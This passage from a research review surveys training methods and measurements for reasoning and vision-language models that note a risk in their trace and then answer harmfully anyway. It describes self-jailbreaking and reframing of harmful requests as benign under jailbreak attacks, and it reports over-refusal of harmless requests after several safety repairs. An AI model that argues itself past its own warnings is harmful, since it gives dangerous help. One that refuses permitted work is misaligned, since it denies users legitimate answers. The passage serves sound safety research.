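Lou and colleagues also judged the trace and the answer separately, which is the closest any of these studies comes to counting overrides. The table shows the percentage of FigStep inputs with each combination of judgments.

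| Model | Safe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, harmful answer | Harmful trace, safe answer | Harmful trace, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 13.6 | 29.4 | 14.2 | 42.8 |
| R1-Onevision with TiS | 81.6 | 15.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 8.8 | 30.2 | 6.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaVA-CoT with TiS | 81.4 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

After training, 97.2% of R1-Onevision's traces were safe, but 16% of those safe traces still led to a harmful answer, down from 68% before training. Nearly all the remaining harmful answers followed a safe trace.

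Some of these may be overrides, but a safe trace doesn't necessarily contain a warning. In one case, LLaVA-CoT planned its answer without mentioning any risk, and the trace counted as safe because the harmful details appeared only in the answer. Lou and colleagues also saw models notice a harmful intent and then reinterpret the request as educational or humorous. Mao and colleagues counted this benign reframing in text models, but Lou and colleagues give no count for images.

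The table also shows that the models corrected themselves more often after training. The share of R1-Onevision's harmful traces that ended in a safe answer rose from a quarter to 13 of 14, and LLaVA-CoT's rose from about a tenth to 32 of 34. But harmful traces had become so rare that most of the overall improvement came from avoiding harmful reasoning rather than correcting it.

### Small safety sets for text models

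Text-only models may need very little safety data. Yong and Bach got s1.1-7B to refuse reliably by training it briefly on a small amount of safety reasoning data, although this changed the model's answers more than its excuses.

A larger training set doesn't necessarily make a model safer. When Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning based on explicit safety policies, its average attack success rate over five tests fell from 41.72% to 16.16%. Training on SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples, left the average at 42.34%. One likely reason is that SafeChain includes only prompts for which all five responses sampled from a large reasoning model were safe. This filter removes the prompts on which that model sometimes fails, which are probably the most useful ones for correcting overrides.

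### Correcting the trace where it goes wrong

Mao and colleagues propose a training method, Chain-of-Guardrail, that starts from the model's own failures. The model first answers 15,000 harmful text prompts. The method divides each reasoning trace into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy, and a classifier identifies any self-jailbreak and its type. The model then repairs its trace in one of two ways and writes a new answer.

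Safety Recomposition keeps the original risk awareness and rewrites the other two parts. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole trace and adds a final self-check that revisits the faulty reasoning. In an invented example, a user asks for a message to persuade a colleague to share a password.

| Part of the trace | Original | Safety Recomposition | Safety Backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness | This could give the user access to someone else's account. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
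| Risk analysis | The user is probably just locked out of a shared account. | Nothing shows that the colleague has agreed to share access. | Unchanged |
| Response strategy | I'll write the message and add a note about privacy. | I'll decline and suggest asking the IT department. | Unchanged |
| Self-check | None | None | I only guessed that the account was shared, and a privacy note wouldn't prevent misuse. I'll decline and suggest the IT department. |

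For Safety Recomposition, the researchers fine-tune the model on the whole repaired trace and the new answer. For Safety Backtrack, they leave the original trace out of the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed only over the tokens of the self-check and the answer

The model still reads the faulty reasoning but isn't trained to produce it. A model that learns to write an excuse and then correct it may well write the excuse without the correction. Including the original trace in the loss for Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak and from 26.83% to 59.76% under the PAIR jailbreak.

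The table gives the average ASR over five safety tests, followed by the average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and code, both in per cent. SafeKey is an earlier method that strengthens a model's internal safety signals during training.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.72, 81.28 | 36.28, 83.60 | 39.81, 85.77 |
| STAR-1 | 16.16, 79.57 | 17.41, 79.63 | 14.88, 76.95 |
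| SafeKey | 9.40, 73.48 | 8.05, 75.17 | 9.61, 75.00 |
| Safety Backtrack | 11.48, 80.78 | 8.71, 83.34 | 9.88, 83.57 |
| Safety Recomposition | 11.46, 79.89 | 8.00, 83.21 | 6.13, 84.91 |

Both versions of Chain-of-Guardrail are about as safe as SafeKey and lose much less accuracy. The smaller loss may not be due to targeting the override. The model writes the repairs in its own words, while the STAR-1 traces come from DeepSeek-R1, and training on its own style of reasoning could by itself help a model keep its abilities. Training the same model on completely new safe traces that it writes for the same prompts could separate the two explanations.

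Mao and colleagues measured final ASR rather than overrides, but a very low ASR limits how common overrides can be. Safety Recomposition lowered Qwen3-32B's ASR on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%. If about 80% of the original failures were overrides, then overrides fell from roughly 28% of prompts to at most 3.2%. The ASR doesn't show whether the model now acts on its warnings or has simply learned to refuse anything that resembles the training prompts. Those prompts were all harmful, and the accuracy tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so over-refusal is a real possibility. The method also hasn't been tried on images.

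### Choosing examples by the refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues use their refusal probe to choose which examples to train on. Their method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, gives each example a misalignment score:

misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end of the trace

An example that scores 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end has a drop of 0.7. The researchers scored 40,000 text examples from WildJailbreak's training set and fine-tuned two R1-distilled models on the 700 with the largest drops. The table gives results in per cent, first for the 7B model and then for the 8B model.

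| Training examples | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2, 32.0 | 38.0, 19.0 | 45.4, 42.7 |
| All 40,000 | 1.0, 2.5 | 1.0, 2.0 | 42.9, 40.7 |
| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 1.5, 4.0 | 1.8, 6.5 | 43.7, 40.8 |
| 700 chosen by the cliff | 3.0, 5.0 | 6.0, 6.0 | 44.7, 41.7 |

Training on the 700 examples provides most of the safety benefit of full training and reduces accuracy less on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak is three to six times as high as with full training, so Yin and colleagues are a little generous in calling the results comparable.

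It's also unclear how much selecting examples by the cliff contributes. The main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, and STAR-1 suggests small training sets can work well without a probe. If the probe mainly detects harmful topics, the method may be selecting the most blatant requests instead of the ones where the model was about to refuse. Running the probe again after training would show whether the cliff had disappeared.

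### Comparing branches of the same trace

A reasoning trace can be sound until one step goes wrong, so Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, compare different continuations of the same beginning. They built a dataset, SSUI, from about 25,000 harmless images. One language model wrote questions that are harmless alone but dangerous when combined with an image, and others wrote and checked step-by-step explanations of the danger. After human review, 4,779 examples remained.

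Their training method, Safety-aware Reasoning Path Optimization (SRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes a reasoning path, with examples from SSUI as a guide.
2. At each step, it samples several continuations until one reaches the reference answer and another doesn't.
3. Training makes the successful continuation more likely relative to the unsuccessful one, and also makes the reference path in SSUI more likely.

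The loss combines the two aims:

J = J_ref + 0.3 × J_align

J_ref is the usual fine-tuning loss on the reference path, and J_align adds up this quantity over the steps:

−k log σ(log p(good continuation | earlier steps) − log p(bad continuation | earlier steps))

The constant k sets the strength of the comparison. Both continuations follow the same earlier steps, so if those steps include a warning and only one continuation refuses, the pair trains the model directly against overriding the warning. The paper doesn't report how many pairs are like this.

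Cai and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of staying safe through a long chain of reasoning, but they didn't compare short chains with long ones. Their main example points to a different cause. A user asks how much disinfectant and toilet cleaner to use together, and the model calculates the quantities without noticing that the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. It could miss that danger just as easily in a short chain.

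The researchers tested SRPO with images on two ordinary multimodal models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety score on VLSBench rose from 20.45% to 67.43%, and LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3's rose from 18.56% to 50.74%. On MSSBench, where refusing everything doesn't help, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 55.36% to 73.89% and LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3's from 56.35% to 71.20%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SRPO also did better than standard fine-tuning and two established preference methods.

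Cai and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge reasoning paths on a new benchmark, RSBench, and safety and usefulness both improved by more than 20 points. But they had used RSBench to choose the weight of 0.3 in the loss, so the benchmark isn't an independent test. They didn't count overrides or measure general ability.

### Scoring each step by itself

In *PRISM*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2025) also train on preferred steps, but they judge each step by its own text. They first teach a model to write four labelled parts: an analysis of the request, a description of the image as it relates to the request, reasoning about the two together, and an answer. The dataset for this stage, PRISM-CoT, has about 3,000 harmful examples written by GPT-4o and 3,000 harmless ones.

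They then use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations as branches of a tree. From each step the model proposes three next steps, and the search chooses among them by this score:

Q ÷ N + 1.5 √(ln N_parent ÷ N)

Q is the total reward a step has received, N is how often the search has visited it, and N_parent is how often the search has visited the step before it. The first term favours steps that have scored well, and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried. GPT-4o supplies the rewards. For harmless requests, the reward for a later step also counts towards the steps before it. For harmful requests it doesn't, because the researchers didn't want to penalise a sound early step when a later one goes wrong.

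The search produced PRISM-DPO, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse step. The researchers used it for direct preference optimisation, combined with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives results in per cent, except for MM-Vet-v2, a test of general ability scored from 0 to 100. MIS requires a model to combine several images, and PRISM's training data had no multi-image examples.

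| Model | ASR, JailbreakV-28K, text attacks | ASR, MIS, hard | MM-Vet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.71 | 78.02 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-VL with PRISM | 1.46 | 11.29 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.61 | 78.81 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with PRISM | 2.85 | 20.00 | 20.4 |

The MIS result is impressive, and the training data seems to explain much of it. Without training examples in which the danger comes from combining the text and the image, Qwen2-VL's ASR on the hard part of MIS rose to 55.25%. The full training lowered Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet-v2 score by 5.5 points. LLaVA-1.5 improved on that test, probably because its initial score was low and the harmless examples taught it new skills. As with SRPO, the tests measured final safety, and neither base model is a reasoning model.

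### More safety reasoning for harder requests

A single sentence of warning may not be enough when a harmful request is buried in a complicated task. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, argue that the amount of safety reasoning has to grow with the complexity of the request. They represent a prompt as an average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones:

x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) ÷ (k + 1)

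Their theorem concerns t, the number of safety statements in the trace. To refuse the prompt, the model needs

t = Ω(k)

which means that t must grow at least in proportion to k. Roughly, the harmful concept makes up only 1 ÷ (k + 1) of the prompt, so each statement about it has that much less effect on the decision. If one harmless concept requires two statements, for example, nine would require ten.

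The result depends on strong assumptions: the concepts are independent and have equal weight, only one is harmful, and the trace influences the answer as if the model were learning from labelled examples. A real model could write one sentence that identifies the purpose of the whole request, and that sentence might affect the answer more than ten statements about its parts. The theorem is also of little use for understanding overrides, because a safety judgement in its setup can only favour refusal or be absent, so nothing in it corresponds to a sentence in favour of helping.

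Wei and colleagues support the theorem with text-only tests on Qwen3-1.7B. On the simplest of three jailbreak levels, safety reasoning made up 55.1% of the trace when the model refused and 27.2% when it complied. On the hardest level, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%. These results show only a correlation, since a model that is about to refuse is more likely to write about safety.

However, the theorem is about the amount of safety reasoning, not its share. Multiplying the shares for refusals by the average trace length at each level gives about 204, 298 and 272 tokens. These estimates are rough because the average lengths include failed cases, but they don't show the steady increase that the theorem would suggest.

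Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO) trains models to adjust their safety reasoning to the request. A short round of fine-tuning teaches the model to begin its trace with a separate paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then uses the sum of two rewards:

A = R + G

R depends on the opening paragraph. It is 1 if the safety reasoning suits the complexity of the request, 0 if the reasoning is too shallow or too long, and −1 if the paragraph isn't about safety. G is 1 for an appropriate answer and −1 for an inappropriate one. The untrained version of the same model scores both.

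| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 99.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with RAPO | 7.4 | 90.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9 | 97.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with RAPO | 15.8 | 91.2 | 41.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.7 | 96.0 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RAPO | 5.6 | 93.6 | 30.3 |

The models became much safer, although they also refused more harmless requests. By the end of training, the judge considered only 39.25% of Qwen3-8B's safety paragraphs adequate. The model's attack success rate was still low, which casts some doubt on the idea that it needs a precisely matched amount of safety reasoning. Wei and colleagues didn't test images or count overrides, and their attack success rate includes harmful text in the trace as well as in the answer.

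### Learning the words of a warning

Training can teach a model to write better warnings without making its answers depend on them. In safe example traces, the warning and the refusal nearly always appear together. A model could learn to predict each from the prompt alone and reach the same training loss as a model whose refusals depend on its warnings. On an unfamiliar request, it might then write a familiar warning and answer anyway.

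Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 100 risky inputs. It writes a warning for 40 of the inputs but still answers 10 of those harmfully, so its risk-visual neglect rate (RVNR) is 25%. If training makes it write a warning every time but leaves its answers unchanged, its traces will look more careful. But its attack success rate (ASR) will still be 50%, and its RVNR will double to 50% because all 50 harmful answers will now follow a warning.

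PRISM is vulnerable to this problem because a well-written safety step can get a high score even if the branch ends in a harmful answer. The final answer is scored separately, which should reduce the problem, but the reward does not link the two scores. SRPO scores a continuation by where it ends, so a warning earns nothing if the model then ignores it. Outside safety training, Remember-R1's reward for mentioning what is visible in the image raises a similar question.

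The problem could arise in practice with RAPO's two rewards. When the answer is harmful, the total reward is 1 − 1 = 0 if the warning before it was adequate and −1 if the warning was shallow. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each output with others for the same prompt. If the model writes four harmful answers and only the first has an adequate warning, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.75. The first output is above average, so training makes all of it more likely, including the harmful answer. The effect weakens once some of the outputs are refusals, because refusals score higher.

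An ablation by Wei and colleagues suggests that rewarding the warning alone achieves little. After the first round of fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.1% on WildJailbreak. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 34.4% with only the warning reward and to 22.3% with only the answer reward, if the paper's labels mean that each reward was used by itself. Using both rewards lowered it to 15.8%, so rewarding good warnings seems to help when the answer is also rewarded.

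Training could connect warnings and answers more closely by rewarding a warning only when the answer is appropriate, much as Tian and colleagues did with their reward for judging the picture. If RAPO used this rule, all four outputs in the example would score −1, so training wouldn't favour any of them.

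## Checking that a repair works and what it costs

Most studies of repairs report a lower attack success rate (ASR), but a model can achieve that by refusing every request that looks alarming or by misunderstanding harmful ones. To detect misunderstandings, *MMAligner* (2026) has a language model judge whether each answer to a harmful request addresses the request, addresses part of it or is off-topic.

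A repaired model may also write fewer warnings, which leaves fewer cases to count. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to mark people or objects in pictures. In one test, the models could only choose a target by relying on a stereotype, for example when asked which group in a street scene uses drugs. VisionReasoner-7B's trace contained an argument for refusal on 64.5% of these requests, but the model marked a target on more than 99%. It therefore overrode at least 98% of those arguments. Such counts are rare for tasks with images, but a model trained to return coordinates may override its warnings far more often than one that answers in words.

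The researchers then fine-tuned the model to refuse in plain text, which raised its refusal rate from 0.6% to 95.8%. But these refusals have no reasoning trace, so there are no warnings to count. Another version keeps the trace, states the refusal there and returns placeholder coordinates. It refused 83.8% of the requests, and researchers can check it for overrides, which they can't do with the plain-text version.

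### A before-and-after test

A test of a repair needs to measure both what the model does after a warning and what it does with harmless requests:

1. Collect risky inputs and a closely matched harmless input for each, such as the same picture with a harmless question. Use none of the data that went into building the repair.
2. Run the original and repaired models on every input several times, with the same settings.
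3. On the risky inputs, record the ASR, the warning rate (the share of traces with an early warning) and the override rate (the share of those traces that end in a harmful answer, as in RVNR).
4. On the harmless inputs, record over-refusal. Count off-topic answers separately.
5. Measure accuracy on ordinary image tasks, and separate refusals from wrong answers.

Harmful and harmless test cases have to be matched with some care. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) asks the model to describe an image and changes only the instruction written in the image from harmful to harmless. Shayegani and colleagues kept the picture and question the same but added neutral facts. For example, asking "Who is the researcher?" about a picture of two strangers invites a stereotype, but the question is fair once the text gives each person's job.

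### Two repairs with the same attack success rate

Suppose a researcher tests two repairs on the model from the earlier count, using 200 risky inputs and 200 harmless ones. All the numbers are again invented.

| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky inputs with a warning | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| Harmful answers after a warning | 36 | 16 | 12 |
| Risky inputs without a warning | 80 | 40 | 160 |
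| Harmful answers without a warning | 64 | 24 | 28 |
| ASR | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Warning rate | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Over-refusal | 8% | 8% | 35% |
| Task accuracy | 65% | 64% | 65% |

As in the earlier count, the harm rates with and without a warning add up to the ASR once each is weighted by its share of the inputs:
- Repair A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%
- Repair B: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 17.5% = 20%

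Task accuracy doesn't distinguish Repair A from Repair B. Repair A makes the model warn more often and act on its warnings, while Repair B makes it refuse more requests of all kinds, usually without a warning, and leaves the remaining warnings as weak as before.

Repair B has fewer overrides in total than Repair A, 12 against 16, so the raw count would favour the wrong repair. The override rate can also mislead, because it can fall without any more answers becoming safe. If a repair only added warnings to the 16 inputs that the original model already answered safely without one, the rate would fall from 30% to 26% (36 ÷ 136). Repair A's drop to 10% is too large to be explained this way. Repair B's rate is less certain, because 12 overrides in 40 traces could reflect a true rate between about 18% and 45%.

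### Nine defences on four text models

Ri and colleagues compared nine defences on attack success rate, over-refusal and signs of deliberation. Three of them work during generation. SafePath inserts a phrase, SafeRemind inserts reminders when the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply, and PSR stops every 32 tokens to ask the model whether the text so far is harmful. The other six, which include STAR-1, SafeKey and RAPO, change the model's weights. The researchers tested the defences on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals.

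No defence improved both ASR and over-refusal on any model. The table gives ASR followed by over-refusal, in per cent, for two of the nine.

| Model | No defence | SafePath, inserted phrase | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9, 6.0 | 68.2, 13.5 | 34.7, 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6, 21.2 | 30.7, 49.1 | 17.7, 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3, 38.5 | 31.9, 71.9 | 55.4, 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5, 44.9 | 22.5, 48.8 | 44.0, 67.5 |

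Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. That is fair for Phi-4-Reasoning, which refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones with SafePath's phrase. It's too harsh for Qwen3-8B, which got better at telling the two apart with RAPO. Its refusal rate rose from 13.1% to 65.3% on harmful prompts and from 6.0% to 35.0% on harmless ones, so the odds of refusing a harmful prompt went from 2.4 to 3.5 times the odds of refusing a harmless one. Many users still wouldn't accept that many refusals of harmless prompts.

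RAPO may have performed poorly on the last two models partly because of how the researchers had to adapt it to those models' output formats.

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues, who developed RAPO, found that Qwen3-8B refused only 9.6% of harmless XSTest requests after training, compared with 35.0% here. XSTest is easier than FalseReject, one of the sets that Ri and colleagues used. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B refused 1.1% of XSTest and 7.9% of FalseReject. Even on XSTest, though, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that over-refusal rose from 1.6% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 41.2% after SafePath training and 36.4% after STAR-1.

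To look for signs of deliberation, Ri and colleagues again counted how often each trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. SafePath's phrase lowered the average number of switches per trace from 1.20 to 0.72 in Qwen3-8B and from 1.43 to 0.56 in Olmo-3-7B-Think. The number of switches that significantly changed the answer fell from 0.10 to 0.07 per trace in Qwen and from 0.19 to 0.03 in Olmo.

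The paper treats the drop in switches as a loss of deliberation, but it could also be a good sign, because a repair that stopped overrides would lower the count. Counting switches in each direction separately would show which explanation is right.

ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own traces, reduced both kinds of switch. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which train it on traces from other sources, left the number of effective switches about the same and made the outcome harder to predict from the first token.

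All of this evidence is text-only. For it to carry over to images, a model would have to become inclined to refuse as early from a picture as from words, and separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well with pictures as without. The first condition is doubtful when the model first puts the danger into words in the trace, and in such cases the trace may matter more than it did with text alone.

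Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, give some reason to doubt that. They rewrote image–text inputs as single sentences with the same meaning and compared 13 models on both versions. All 13 did worse on harmless requests with the image than with text alone, and 12 were less safe. The rewritten sentences may state the intent more plainly, which would explain some of the gap.

### Harmless requests with alarming pictures

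In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), models refused fewer than 7% of harmless questions when there was no image. With a harmful image, nine of the ten models refused up to 26%, and the tenth refused more.

CSR-Bench includes 296 harmless inputs with sensitive wording that the picture explains, such as violent language about a video game. The table gives the percentage of risky inputs that each model handled safely and the percentage of harmless inputs that it answered normally.

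| Model | Risky, handled safely | Harmless, answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning version | 56.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 93.4 |

The reasoning versions were less safe but much more willing to answer harmless requests. Part of the safety difference is probably that the other versions refuse too readily, so results on risky inputs alone could make reasoning look more damaging to safety than it is. Gemini 3 Pro shows that a model can do fairly well on both safety and answering harmless requests.

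Researchers still test repairs on MOSSBench, an older set of harmless image–text inputs that resemble unsafe ones. The table gives over-refusal rates before and after repair, as percentages.

| Repair | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text refusals | Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on text refusals | VisionReasoner-7B | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| TiS | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 21.0 | 64.0 |
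| VLGuard | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 21.0 | 95.0 |

The first two rows come from Shayegani and colleagues, who took the other two from *SafeGRPO*, a training study by Rong and colleagues (2026). The TiS result matters most because Lou and colleagues reported large safety gains from TiS on other reasoning models. If TiS affected those models similarly, much of the gain may have come from refusing more.

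Shayegani and colleagues also measured over-refusal on harmless inputs that resembled their training data, where it never exceeded 5.3%. A developer who tested only on those inputs would have missed most of the over-refusal. The harmless training examples also need to include requests for an answer in words. When the researchers removed these, Qwen3-VL-8B's over-refusal on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%.

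*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 38.4% over-refusal on MOSSBench for SRPO, the method that trains on branches of the same trace, compared with 24.6% for the base model. The paper's own method, SAFE-PRO, teaches the model to ask the user a question when the intent is unclear. With SAFE-PRO, over-refusal was 19.7%, and accuracy on MSSBench was 79.62%, compared with 73.89% for SRPO. These results are promising, but a clarifying question, like a refusal, leaves the request unanswered, so a test should record how often the model asks one when the request was already clear.

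### When caution stops a model from describing a picture

A repair can also worsen answers to harmless questions. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three non-reasoning models ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. They call this a safety instruction, although it concerns unsupported claims rather than dangerous requests. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained, first without the instruction and then with it.

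| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0, 32 | 0, 28 | 0, 56 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0, 13 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7, 44 | 4, 40 | 6, 36 |

To test whether the models still used the image when they abstained, the researchers corrupted it and measured how much the score of the first output token changed. The score changed for abstentions as well as answers, so the image still influenced the output. But the first token of an abstention is the start of a refusal, so its dependence on the image doesn't show that the model had the right answer.

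Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from the difference between abstentions and answers, then subtracted it from the model's hidden states. On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong answers from 5% to 10%, so most of the extra answers were right. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong ones rose from 3% to 33%. About half of those extra answers were right, which is what guessing would achieve. The model was clearly too cautious on VQA-v2, but the evidence that it knew the answers and withheld them is much weaker on POPE.

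The before-and-after test should count abstentions separately from wrong answers. It should also include some questions that can't be answered from the picture, like those in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), so that a model gets no credit for guessing.

### Whether the judges agree

Agreement between judges can look high when the judges are barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with two judges:

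κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each label 5% of traces as overrides and agree on 93% of all traces. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% by chance, so κ is only 0.26. Overrides may become this rare after a good repair, and researchers should then measure the judges' agreement on a sample that includes extra suspected overrides.

Ri and colleagues used a version of kappa for three judges to measure agreement between the language models that labelled sentences in their traces. Kappa was 0.636, which is usually considered substantial agreement, and all three models gave the same label to 64.4% of the sentences. Claude Opus 4.7, used as an extra check, declined to label 9.4% of the traces, almost all of them on harmful prompts. If a judge skips more outputs from one model than from another, the comparison between the two models is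 unfair.

Judges can also agree on a wrong grade. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reproduces the grading instructions recommended for VLSBench. Under these instructions, a lenient judge could class an answer that contains both a disclaimer and harmful instructions as safe with a warning. A repair that only taught the model to add disclaimers would then appear to work. People should read a sample of outputs from the original and repaired models without knowing which model wrote each one.

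### Deleting or reversing the warning

Even a good result on all these measures leaves open whether the warning causes the refusal. The direct check is to change the warning:

1. Take traces from the repaired model that contain an early warning and end in a refusal, and cut each one just after the warning.
2. Make four versions. Keep the warning, delete it, replace it with a neutral sentence of similar length, or reverse it so that it describes the image and request as safe.
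3. With the image and request in place, let the model finish each version 50 times, and record the share of refusals.
4. Do the same with the original model.

The invented refusal rates below, in per cent, show two possible results for the repaired model.

| Version | The warning matters | The warning doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 90 | 90 |
| Neutral sentence | 46 | 89 |
| Deleted | 45 | 90 |
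| Reversed | 25 | 88 |

If the gap between the kept and neutral versions grows from 15 points before the repair to 44 points after it, the repair has made the model rely more on its warnings. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may write the warning again a sentence later. To rule that out, the researcher can also make the model answer immediately after the cut.

The outcome in the second column can be good, because a model that refuses a dangerous request even after its trace describes the request as safe is hard to mislead. But the written warning isn't what keeps such a model safe, so monitoring the trace for warnings would reveal little about what the model will do.

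The same edit can also be applied to harmless inputs. If inserting a false warning makes the model refuse a question about a kitchen knife, the repair has trained it to follow a warning's wording even when the picture doesn't support it.

Nobody appears to have published this check on traces about images. In the closest experiment, which used only text, Ri and colleagues sampled answers before and after each switch but did not edit the model's sentences.
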